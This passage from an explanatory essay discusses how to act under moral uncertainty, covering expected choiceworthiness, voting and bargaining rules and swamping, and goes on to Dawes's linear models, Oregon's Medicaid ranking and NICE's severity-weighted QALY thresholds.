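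How she should divide it may depend on why she takes the welfare view seriously. Suppose someone used to think that a relative's welfare mattered ten times as much as a stranger's, and now suspects that everyone's welfare matters equally. If the idea appeals to her because it is simple, she should probably lower her relatives to the strangers' level. If it appeals to her because it is arbitrary who her relatives are, she should probably raise strangers to her relatives' level, which makes helping a stranger ten times as important as before. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, similarly thinks that how we compare views should depend on their content, including the claims that justify their scores. But the two versions of the welfare view rank every possible act the same way, so no judgement about a case can favour one over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises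 the question of how we could ever get evidence about which is right.

Constructivists deny that there is any such fact. They think the correct exchange rate is whatever a person would arrive at by reasoning well about what to do, given her doubts. Suppose the woman is sure on reflection that she should keep her promise, but equally sure that she should break it if the food bank had twice as many parcels and the welfare view scored driving at 24. The rule gives both verdicts only if she multiplies the welfare view's scores by something between 0.625 and 1.25. This approach needs no mysterious quantities, but she can't use the rule to check her judgement about the promise, because she used that judgement to set the scale. The 200-unit penalty for a broken promise had the same limitation. The scale could still help her with other choices.

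### Giving each view an equal say

If two views can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each an influence that depends only on its credence. Under *variance voting*, we subtract a view's average score from each of its scores, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Doubling all of a view's scores also doubles its standard deviation, so the results stay the same.

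The duty view's scores of 10 and 0 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so they become 1 and −1. The welfare view's scores become −1 and 1. Weighted by credence, keeping the promise now scores 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and breaking it scores −0.2. With only two options, any view that isn't indifferent between them gets scores of 1 and −1, so when two such views disagree, the one with more credence always wins.

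Suppose the woman could also take a third option, helping her friend in the morning and driving in the afternoon, which would score 8 on the duty view and 9 on the welfare view.

| | Duty view | Welfare view | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance voting | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Split the day | 8 | 9 | 8.4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Break the promise | 0 | 12 | 4.8 | −0.44 | −0.4 |

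The last column uses the *Borda rule*, a voting method that MacAskill and colleagues recommend for views that rank options without measuring the gaps between them. On each view, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. We then weight each view's scores by our credence in that view. Keeping the promise scores highest because the rule doesn't count how close splitting the day comes to the best option on both views.

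*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that a sensible moral view could consist only of a ranking of options. Such a view might rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without any measure of how much worse each option is. But it would be absurd to deny that bombing the school is much worse than giving a dollar less.

Both voting methods depend on which options we include. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively include only the ones available, because nobody could survey every conceivable option. In their example, a manager must hire a single mother, a well-qualified graduate or a young man from a poor background:

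| Moral view | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Show compassion | 30% | Mother, graduate, young man |
| Hire the best qualified | 30% | Graduate, young man, mother |
| Do the most good for society | 40% | Young man, mother, graduate |

By the Borda rule, the manager should hire the young man. But if the mother withdraws, he should hire the graduate, because he has 60 per cent credence in views that rank the graduate above the young man. Good manners gave Sen's dinner guest a reason to let an apple he didn't choose affect his decision, but it is hard to see why the mother's withdrawal should affect the manager's choice between the other two. Including all possible options in the ranking would avoid this problem, but there are infinitely many of them, and there may be no principled way to decide how much weight each part of that range gets.

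Variance voting also ignores how much is at stake on one view compared with another. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if the views can't be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake. This is reasonable if the views really are incomparable, but a great deal then depends on knowing when they are.

### Rules that need no exchange rate

The woman could follow the view she has most credence in, her *favourite theory*, and keep her promise. She would not have to compare the views' scales, but this method ignores how much is at stake. Its result also depends on how we count views. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, but who divides the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions that give slightly different weights to the worse off. Her favourite theory is then utilitarianism, although she is almost certain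 that it is false.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this, but a series of such choices can leave her worse off on every view. If she finds three views about equally likely, she may judge B more likely to be right than A, C more likely than B, and a slightly worse version of A more likely than C. If she starts with A and swaps each time, she ends up with the worse version of A, which every view ranks below A itself. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended the favourite-theory rule with Olle Torpman in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave it up in 2022 because, over a series of choices, it can lead to results that are worse in expectation on every view a person takes seriously.

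In 2009 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a *moral parliament*, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates can trade votes, so a minority can win on the issues that matter most to it. To stop the majority from winning everything, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of being chosen were equal to its share of the vote.

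Suppose the woman faces two choices. For the duty side, getting its way is worth 10 on the first choice and 1 on the second. For the welfare side, it is worth 2 on the first and 12 on the second. If they fail to agree, there is a 60 per cent chance that the duty side decides both choices and a 40 per cent chance that the welfare side does, which gives them expected values of 6.6 and 5.6. If they agree that the duty side decides the first choice and the welfare side the second, they get 10 and 12. Both gain from the deal, and both would still gain if the welfare side's numbers were doubled.

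Bargaining therefore avoids the comparison problem, and it lets stakes count within each view. But it works best when the delegates have something to trade, and they have nothing to trade if the woman's only choice is whether to keep her promise. The results also depend on what happens if the talks fail, and a lottery is only one possibility.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr drops whole theories from the calculation. On her approach, as *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes it, the woman asks what an option's true choiceworthiness might be and how likely each answer is. If λ stands for a possible answer, the formula is:

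E(A) = the sum, over every λ, of λ × the probability that A's true choiceworthiness is λ

She might think there is a 60 per cent chance that keeping the promise is better by 10 and a 40 per cent chance that breaking it is better by 12. Keeping it then has an expected advantage of 6 − 4.8, or 1.2. She doesn't have to convert between scales, because both numbers are guesses about the same quantity. She must still decide whether the 12 should be 24, and she may be no better able to tell than before. But she only has to compare possible answers about these two options, not two complete moral theories.

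### A utility function one level up?

The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same form as the additive formula for welfare and liberty, with credences as the weights. If every view assigns numbers on a common scale, the rule gives each option one score and so ranks them all. The woman acts like someone who is certain of a mixed view on which this promise is worth 6 and driving is worth 4.8.

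Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same result if we replace people with moral views. Suppose the rankings meet his premises, one of which is that the woman agrees with the views whenever they are unanimous. Then she must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the views' scores. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't solve the comparison problem.

The rule therefore rebuilds a single utility function, but it doesn't claim that the function explains why an act is right. The woman believes that one of the two views is true, and she uses the score to judge what is reasonable while she doesn't know which. She doesn't believe that keeping her promise is right because it scores 6. If her credence in the welfare view rose to 0.7, breaking the promise would score higher, by 8.4 to 3, although nothing about promises would have changed.

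Ross's view fits the rule awkwardly because he thought duties have no fixed weights. The woman can still judge that this particular promise is worth 10, but she must make a new judgement for the next one. If she thinks there is a right answer but can't tell whether it is 5 or 20, she can use the average, 12.5. This is consistent with Ross, who called our verdicts on particular cases probable opinions. There may then be a function that covers all her choices, but she could not write it down in advance.

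Averaging is wrong if a view is incomplete, because then there is no right answer to be unsure about. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests using a range instead, like the range of weights in the charity example. If the promise is worth anything from 5 to 20, keeping it scores from 3 to 12 when the woman's credence in the duty view is 0.6. Breaking it scores 4.8, so neither option is better throughout the range. If her credence in the duty view were only 0.1, keeping the promise would score from 0.5 to 2 and breaking it would score 10.8, so breaking it would be better throughout the range. A little credence in an incomplete view therefore doesn't have to leave every choice undecided. But a view that only ranks options puts no limits on the range, so even a slight credence in it could leave almost every choice undecided.

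Optional acts also cause trouble. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, imagine that you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in its path. Common-sense morality permits you to do this but doesn't require it. The rule can permit both options only if their scores happen to tie. Kaczmarek and Lloyd therefore separate a reason's power to *require* an act from its power to *justify* one. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least equal to the requiring strength of every alternative. They illustrate the common-sense view with these numbers:

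| | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your legs | 0.5 | 10 |
| Save the five | 5 | 5 |

Both acts are permissible. Suppose you also have some credence in a demanding view that gives keeping your legs a justifying strength of only 0.5 and otherwise uses the same numbers. If we average the two kinds of strength separately, you may keep your legs as long as your credence in the common-sense view is at least about 47 per cent. This seems better than forbidding one act whenever the scores don't tie, but it requires two functions instead of one.

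MacAskill and Ord are less worried about demanding views, such as Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They argue that a slight credence in Singer's view is not enough to require giving, even though everyone agrees that giving is permissible, because someone who doubts Singer should also have some credence that she has more reason to spend the money on herself. By their rough estimate, she should give if her credence in Singer's view is at least 10 per cent, and may keep the money if it is below 1 per cent.

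### When one view swamps the rest

A view can dominate the calculation even if the person deciding gives it very little credence. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, under which the lie scores 9.9, and 1 per cent in a view that bans lying absolutely. If lying scores minus infinity under the ban, its expected score is also minus infinity, however small his credence in the ban. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in an absolute ban on letting ten people die. Both options then have an expected score of minus infinity, so the rule gives him no basis for choosing between them.

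MacAskill and Ord would prefer to treat an absolute ban as a ranking without numbers and use the Borda rule, which tells Doug to lie. They also describe two ways to compare the views. If utilitarianism and the ban agree about the value of a life, a lie outweighs any number of lives. If they agree instead about how bad a lie is, the value of a life is infinitesimal on the absolutist view, and utilitarianism counts saving the ten as 100 times as important as avoiding the lie. Lying then comes out ahead if Doug has only about 0.01 per cent credence in the version of utilitarianism that fits the second comparison. This gives the right answer, but an easy case shouldn't depend on a credence that nobody could measure. Bans with thresholds are simpler. If killing one person is permissible only to save 10,000, the killing counts the same as 10,000 deaths, and the rule works as usual.

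A moral view that assigns very large finite values can also determine the choice, even when a person thinks it is probably wrong. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who could give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. These options score 1,000 and 10 on an impartial view, and 40 and 60 on a family-centred view. If she has 40 per cent credence in the impartial view, the charity has the higher expected value, at 424 to 40. It would still have the higher expected value if she were 98 per cent sure of the family-centred view.

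The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more extreme case, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total happiness would double. If we treat a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness, a person unsure between the two views should support the policy unless she is about 12 billion times as confident in the average view as in the total view.

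Makins points out that swamping comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes it sensible to wear a seat belt. MacAskill and Ord add that tiny chances of enormous outcomes already cause trouble when we are unsure about facts, so any solution to that problem should also work when we are unsure about morality. But the seat belt case differs because we have evidence about how bad car crashes can be. If there is a universal scale of choiceworthiness, every moral view has a version on which everything matters a billion times as much. That version gives the same verdicts as the original, so we can't use judgements about cases to dismiss it. Unless our credence in such versions shrinks fast enough as the stakes grow, the ones with the highest stakes will settle every question.

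Makins proposes that the lottery winner ask how much she would want each option if a moral view were true, rather than how much value that view gives the option. If the impartial view were true, she might put her desire to help the charity at 30 instead of 1,000, because she would still care about her family. If her other numbers stay the same, the family wins by 40 to 36. She doesn't need to convert between scales, because all the numbers now measure her own desires.

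This turns the calculation back into a utility function in the economist's sense, a record of what someone prefers. The disadvantage is that someone who cares little about morality can ignore even a moral view she firmly believes without being irrational. Makins accepts this because he asks only whether her choices fit her aims and beliefs, and people can still criticise her morally.

### Should moral doubt affect what we do?

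Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think the whole project is a mistake. In their view, what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about the facts, but not on her moral doubts. So if the duty view is true, the woman ought to keep her promise even if she is 99 per cent sure that view is false.

Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would be an excuse. A slave owner who was sure that slavery was permissible would then be blameless. MacAskill and Ord reply that they are asking what a rational and conscientious person would choose given a particular set of beliefs, so a slave owner's conduct can fit his beliefs and still be monstrous.

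Weatherson objects that someone who acts on her moral credences cares about doing the right thing, whatever it is, when she should care about what makes it right, such as her friend's need for help. He calls this motive fetishistic. The objection may apply to some people, but the doctor who splits the drug could be moved by Charlotte's suffering and be unsure only how much it counts.

Weatherson also describes Bob, who could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows he won't enjoy the art, but he thinks there is a small chance that appreciating beauty would be good for him anyway. He has nothing to lose by going, yet he doesn't seem to make a mistake by walking past. MacAskill and Ord reply that he does have something to lose, because an hour of boredom is bad for him. They think that if two routes home took equally long and only one passed beautiful buildings, he should take the one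 with the buildings.

Hedden believes nobody can solve the comparison problem. The Nixon example shows that some comparisons are possible, but it involves two nearly identical views. Hedden's claim is more plausible for views as different as utilitarianism and Kant's, for which the best answer may be a voting method that doesn't compare them.

The strongest reason to take moral doubt into account is that we can't follow the advice "do what the true moral view requires" without knowing which view is true. Similarly, a doctor can't follow the advice "give the drug that works" if she doesn't know which of two drugs will cure her patient and which will kill him. MacAskill and Ord also describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and is fairly confident that animals don't matter morally. The risotto is morally better if animals do matter and no worse if they don't, so it would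 be odd for her to choose the foie gras, even if she is right about animals. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski adds that when someone's factual and moral beliefs are linked, ignoring the moral ones can lead to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an alternative.

If moral doubts matter, though, doubts about how to handle them should matter too. The woman might be 70 per cent confident in maximising expected choiceworthiness and 30 per cent confident in following her favourite theory, and then be unsure how to combine the two rules. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal. Andrew Sepielli answers that it may be better to take account of some of our doubts than none. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules eventually lead to the same best option as we go up the levels of uncertainty.

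The woman may not need to go that far, or even find an exact exchange rate. If she can help her friend in the morning and drive in the afternoon, splitting the day has the highest expected choiceworthiness as long as the right multiplier for the welfare view's scores is between a third and four.

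## Is judgement more honest than a formula?

Suppose the woman tells the food bank's manager that she is keeping her promise to her friend because it scored 6 and driving scored only 4.8. He can see how she decided, and can argue that his parcels deserve a higher score. If she had said only that she thought hard and felt she ought to help her friend, he would have had much less to dispute. But 4.8 looks more exact than anything she knows about morality. And if she never wanted to drive, she could have tried different numbers until the promise scored higher.

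Either a formula or judgement can seem more honest, depending on which of three things you mean by honesty. *Openness* is showing what you considered and how much weight you gave it. *Modesty* is claiming no more precision than you have. *Commitment* is choosing your method before you know what answer it will give, so that you can't adjust it to get the answer you want.

A short formula with published weights is open to inspection, but hardly anybody could follow one with thousands of terms. People who rely on judgement can list their reasons, but they may be wrong about them. For example, the ethicists who disapproved more of flipping the switch after thinking about the push probably wouldn't have given the order of the cases as a reason.

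Judgement is more modest than a formula in that people can say "this matters somewhat more" without committing to a number. But a formula can also allow for uncertainty if it uses ranges and leaves some options unranked, and people can be far too sure of a judgement even when they put no number on it.

Writing down a formula makes commitment easier, but only if the people who wrote it then stop adjusting it. Someone who relies on judgement and dislikes where a case is heading can nearly always find some difference from the last case to justify a different answer. A person who sees that her formula leaves out something important should still change it, but she shouldn't change it for a friend and then change it back for a stranger.

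### When a simple sum beats the experts

The strongest evidence for formulas comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of weighted sums, and the sums were more accurate. Twenty-five years later, the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which experts predicted better than a weighted sum that used the same information.

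One of Dawes's examples is the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Its admissions committee rated applicants, and a few years later its teachers rated the students who had got in. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Dawes then put each student's test score, grades and the selectivity of their college on a common scale and simply added them up. The correlation rose to 0.48. The committee's figure comes from just 23 students, but larger studies show the same pattern:

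| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

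Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had recorded did.

A formula's limits are also explicit, because its correlation with outcomes measures how badly it predicts. A dean who heard that a formula's correlation was about 0.4 and his committee's was 0.2 replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes thought the dean was assuming that someone could predict what the formula missed. A rejected applicant complained to her friends that a university had judged her on numbers without an interview, and asked how it could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that it couldn't, and that an interview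 wouldn't have helped.

### Why ethics may be different

In all these studies, researchers could check the predictions against what happened later, such as how long the patients with Hodgkin's disease survived or what grades the students got. No later event will show whether the woman was right to keep her promise. We could test a moral formula against the verdicts of thoughtful people, but then it could at best match them. It could never show that they were wrong, as the weighted sum did with the doctors.

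Dawes did recommend adding up scores even when nobody can measure the result. Universities, for instance, want students who will flourish over a whole career, but they can't wait twenty years to find out who did. Dawes could still assume that intelligence and past achievement help, whatever else is true of the student. His sums work well only when each input affects the result in the same direction regardless of the others. Moral reasons may not work this way. If Dancy is right about the boy who enjoys squashing worms, a sum that always counts enjoyment in an act's favour will give the wrong result for the boy, whatever positive weights are chosen.

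The exact weights may also matter more in ethics. Suppose one person counts liberty twice as much as welfare and another does the reverse. If the two values vary independently, their scores have a correlation of 0.8, which would be very high in psychology. But if the values also follow bell curves, the two people will disagree about which option is better in roughly one pair out of five. That much disagreement is tolerable in college admissions, but more worrying in a choice between two constitutions.

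Dawes's one example of a public moral dispute is over which bullet the Denver police should use. In 1974 the police wanted one that would stop an armed attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and injured them less, and everyone accepted it.

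This is a good argument for separating questions of fact from questions of value. It is a weaker argument for equal weights, because a bullet that is better than the old one in both respects is better under any positive weights. In hard moral cases, no option is better than the others in every respect.

### Fitting a curve to moral judgements

Since no outcome can test a moral theory, philosophers mostly use reflective equilibrium, revising theories and intuitions until they agree. Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares this to drawing a curve through scattered measurements. Each intuition is a data point that may be slightly off, and the theory is the curve. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, goes further and says that intuitions really are a kind of data.

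Suppose promises range in seriousness from 1 to 5, and breaking one is justified only if it does at least 100 extra units of good for each level of seriousness. Someone judges this threshold for levels 1 to 4, and each judgement is 30 units too high or too low. We then try to work out the threshold for level 5 from her judgements.

| Seriousness | Correct figure | Her judgement | Flat rule | Straight line | Curve through every judgement |
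|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 250 | 118 | 130 |
| 2 | 200 | 170 | 250 | 206 | 170 |
| 3 | 300 | 330 | 250 | 294 | 330 |
| 4 | 400 | 370 | 250 | 382 | 370 |
| 5 | 500 | none | 250 | 470 | 50 |

The flat rule is too simple because it sets the same threshold for breaking every promise, though some promises matter more than others. Statisticians call this mistake *underfitting*. The cubic curve in the last column is flexible enough to match all four judgements exactly, so it also fits her errors. It implies that it takes less to justify breaking the most serious promise than the most trivial one. This is *overfitting*. The straight line comes closest to the truth, although it matches none of her judgements exactly.

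How strongly we should prefer simple moral theories depends on how many errors we expect in our intuitions. Suppose two people both start out thinking that a simple theory is four times as likely to be true as a complicated one, and then find that their intuitions fit the complicated one better. The first trusts her intuitions, and thinks she would be 20 times as likely to have them if the complicated theory were true as if the simple one were, so she ends up favouring the complicated theory by five to one. The second expects his intuitions to be wrong often, and thinks he would be only twice as likely to have them, so he still favours the simple theory by two to one. Hanson thinks this is how people with the same intuitions can arrive at different theories.

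Collecting more intuitions helps if their errors are independent, because they tend to cancel out, but it helps much less if the errors share a cause. Beckstead imagines a compass deliberately set to favour the wrong direction. Reading it a hundred times won't show you where north is. Similarly, a hundred variations on torture and dust specks may add little to the first if they all depend on our inability to picture large numbers. Beckstead concludes that we shouldn't reject a theory that does well elsewhere because of a few counterexamples of one kind. He makes an exception for ordinary cases that people are sure about and the theory's supporters had overlooked, such as adding miserable people to a miserable world to raise average wellbeing.

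Hanson argues more boldly in *Minimal Morality* that if intuitions are very unreliable, we should trust only the simplest pattern in them, which is that it is usually good for people to get what they want. He is happy to use only the economist's test of efficiency. In *Intransitivity Is Invisible* he applies the same reasoning to circular rankings like Temkin's. Mistakes would produce some circles even if "better than" is transitive, so he thinks we should attribute the circles to error.

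Random error can explain occasional circles in one person's answers, but it doesn't explain Temkin's circles as well. Temkin estimates that nearly everyone answers his questions the same way, whereas random errors would scatter the answers. To explain these circles as mistakes, Hanson would have to identify a bias that almost all of us share.

### The intuitionist's answer

An intuitionist can accept the comparison with curves and still deny that the simplest curve is the best. In the table, the biggest jump in the woman's judgements is from 170 to 330. If the first two promises were casual remarks and the last two were explicit, the jump might reflect a real moral distinction, since Ross thought that explicit promises bind us more strongly, and the straight line would smooth that distinction away. She can't work out from the four numbers alone whether the jump is a distinction or a mistake,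 so she has to think about promises.

The preference for simplicity needs support too. Beckstead himself says that our judgements about general principles, like those about particular cases, are less reliable than most people believe. On Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan, an intuitionist who had debated Hanson, asks why Hanson is so humble about factual knowledge but so confident in his "One Moral Principle". Hanson could reply that he picks the principle because he trusts moral intuitions so little. But even noisy data can support a complicated curve if there is enough of it, and people have made a great many judgements about promises.

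Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, proposes a different remedy, which is to give less weight to the intuitions most open to bias rather than trust all intuitions less. Most people think it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes dry, but not seriously wrong to buy luxuries instead of giving to famine relief. They also think it makes no moral difference how conspicuous someone's suffering is. If conspicuousness is what makes them judge the two cases differently, they have to give up one of these intuitions. Huemer advises asking which has the most suspicious origin, and he expects the result to differ greatly from common sense.

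Hanson suggests that we should be suspicious of an intuition if it arose through some historical accident, or if it secretly serves our own interests or our group's. The belief that slaves were better off under their masters fails this test badly. "Keep your promises" does well, because Hanson thinks that most intelligent social creatures would come to believe it, and Ross would have little reason to object to that result.

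The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that any such sorting can work. If our values started out distorted, she argues, the judgements we use to sort them are distorted too. This would be decisive if every intuition were distorted in the same direction. But if the distortions differ, we can use some intuitions to catch errors in others, as a person who sees a stick bend in water can check it with her hand. That takes judgement rather than a formula, because we would have to decide how far to trust each intuition before fitting one.

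### Oregon's list

Governments have to make decisions before philosophers agree, and some have tried using a formula to make them. In the late 1980s Oregon planned to extend its Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care, to more people and to fund this by covering fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission published a list of well over a thousand procedures, ranked by how much each cost for the health it produced.

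The list ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix, which can kill a patient within days. Critics found this absurd. Some invented figures show how it can happen. Economists measure health in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and improves someone's life by a tenth for four years, which gives 0.4 QALYs at $100 each. An appendectomy costs $6,000 and gives the patient 50 healthy years, at $120 each. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap 150 teeth and produce 60 QALYs instead of 50.

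The patient with appendicitis is in the same position as Jones in the transmitter room, because the commission had ranked treatments by simple aggregation, which let small benefits to many people outweigh one person's life. The data was also poor, but better data would not have fixed that problem. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the state's rankings with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, so a ranking that was supposed to follow cost-effectiveness was practically unrelated to it.

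The commission started again. Its members were five doctors, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). They gave cost much less weight this time. They sorted treatments into broad categories, ranked the categories using public meetings and their own judgement, and moved individual items by hand when the order looked wrong. The new list had 709 entries, with bacterial pneumonia at the top and babies born without brains at the bottom. Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between a later list and the published estimates, so the rankings had moved closer to cost-effectiveness after the commissioners stopped relying on it.

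Oregon gained little from its openness. Al Gore, then a senator, attacked the plan as rationing for the poor. Other states had drawn much less criticism for dropping thousands of families from Medicaid altogether, perhaps because they had published no list to object to. In August 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first application, partly because the survey behind its quality-of-life scores might undervalue the lives of disabled people. Campaigners still make that argument. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, testimony to the state legislature in 2024, backs a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

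The plan did include a real commitment. Legislators could decide how far down the list the state would pay, but they couldn't change the order, so they couldn't move a favourite treatment above the line. The commissioners could change the order, and they did. They may have moved appendectomies up because they believed that saving a life matters more than treating any number of teeth. That principle is defensible, but someone reading the list would see only the appendectomy's new position.

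### NICE's severity weights

England has kept the formula and added a committee's judgement to it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should buy. Its standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) since April 2026, up from £20,000 to £30,000. For ultra-rare diseases it is £100,000 to £300,000.

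To avoid results like Oregon's, NICE counts health gains for more if the patients are severely ill. It measures severity by *shortfall*, the future health that patients will lose under current care, in QALYs or as a share of what they would otherwise have had. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives the weights:

| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future health lost | QALYs lost |
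|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. Suppose an 80-year-old woman would have had 6 more QALYs but now has 0.2. She has lost only 5.8 QALYs, but that is 97 per cent of her future health, so her treatment gets the top weight of 1.7. If a drug for her costs £50,000 for each QALY it adds, that weight reduces the figure to about £29,400, which is within the threshold. A weight of 1.2 would reduce it only to about £41,700, and NICE would probably reject the drug.

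The weights are explicit, but other choices behind them are easier to miss. In Wailoo's example, 20-year-olds with a certain disease can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60. Without discounting, that loss of 35 would get the top weight. Wailoo explains that NICE discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 and the weight to 1.2. The steps in the table also give small differences too much effect. If patients lose 17.9 QALYs, the NHS may pay up to £42,000 for each one it restores, but if they lose 18, it may pay up to £59,500.

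It is also unclear where 1.2 and 1.7 come from. Until 2022 NICE gave extra weight to treatments that prolonged the lives of dying patients. Its proposals said it dropped this because there was evidence that society values treating severe disease, but none that it places more value on prolonging the lives of dying patients. But its board also wanted the change to cost no more overall. In 2024 NICE reported that the average weight had stayed close to the old average, and planned to investigate if it fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. After a public consultation in 2025, NICE received a recommendation to test whether the weights match what the public values.

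Drug companies think NICE gives severity too little weight. Their trade association, the ABPI, found that 72 per cent of eligible evaluations got no extra weight. Of the cancer treatments that got none, 34 per cent would have qualified under the old rule. The association also worries about the quality-of-life scores NICE adopted in August 2026. Alan Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that they could count against medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them.

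Other critics think NICE already pays too much. The NHS has a limited budget, so money for a new drug comes from other patients' care. If that care produces a QALY for £15,000, spending £35,000 to gain one QALY means other patients lose more than two. NICE (2025) described the latest rise in the threshold as a government decision meant to help the pharmaceutical industry, and board papers from NICE (2025) linked it to a trade deal with the United States. The rise was not based on new evidence about what other patients lose. Ministers now have a limited power to set the threshold, according to the Department of Health and Social Care (2025). *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the industry's estimate of how many patients could benefit. The patients who lose are much harder to count, because nobody knows which care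 the NHS will give up.

### A compromise or a disguise?

An independent committee makes the final decision about each drug, and it also hears from patients, carers and doctors. Severity is the only consideration with a fixed weight. The committee uses its judgement to weigh everything else, including how much to trust the evidence.

Dawes found that people are good at noticing what matters but bad at adding it up, so it might be sensible for the committee to identify the relevant factors and use a formula to combine them. The committee could then include something nobody had thought of, such as a treatment's effect on patients' families, without reworking the whole calculation.

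But the arrangement can also hide how committees weigh the evidence. The ABPI complains that they count the same doubts twice, first by making cautious assumptions about how well a drug works, and then by holding it to a stricter threshold. In 56 per cent of the cases it examined under the old range, the committee used a figure near the lower end or below £20,000. The ABPI has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it would matter even if the decisions were right. Suppose a drug costs £28,000 per QALY. A committee can approve or reject it without leaving the current range, and unless the members explain which end they chose and why, their judgement will look like a calculation based on the £28,000 figure.

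Giving committees more freedom has a drawback that Dawes noticed in university admissions. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, NICE's committees hear from patients with the disease that a new drug treats, but not from the people who will wait longer for a hip operation if the drug is funded. Those people don't know that they will be affected. The threshold is their main protection, which is a good reason to make exceptions difficult.

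Fixing every weight in advance would protect them better, but it would again produce rankings that put tooth caps ahead of treatments for fatal conditions. A better safeguard is to let people overrule the formula only if they state their reason as a rule and apply it to later cases. Oregon's commissioners could have announced that treatments for fatal conditions come before treatments for minor ones, and then checked which other rankings the rule changed. NICE did something like this when it replaced the extra weight it gave to end-of-life treatments with a published rule that covers every severe disease. A committee that accepts £34,000 per QALY for one drug and refuses £28,000 for another, without explaining the difference, is doing what Oregon's commissioners did when they moved items by hand.
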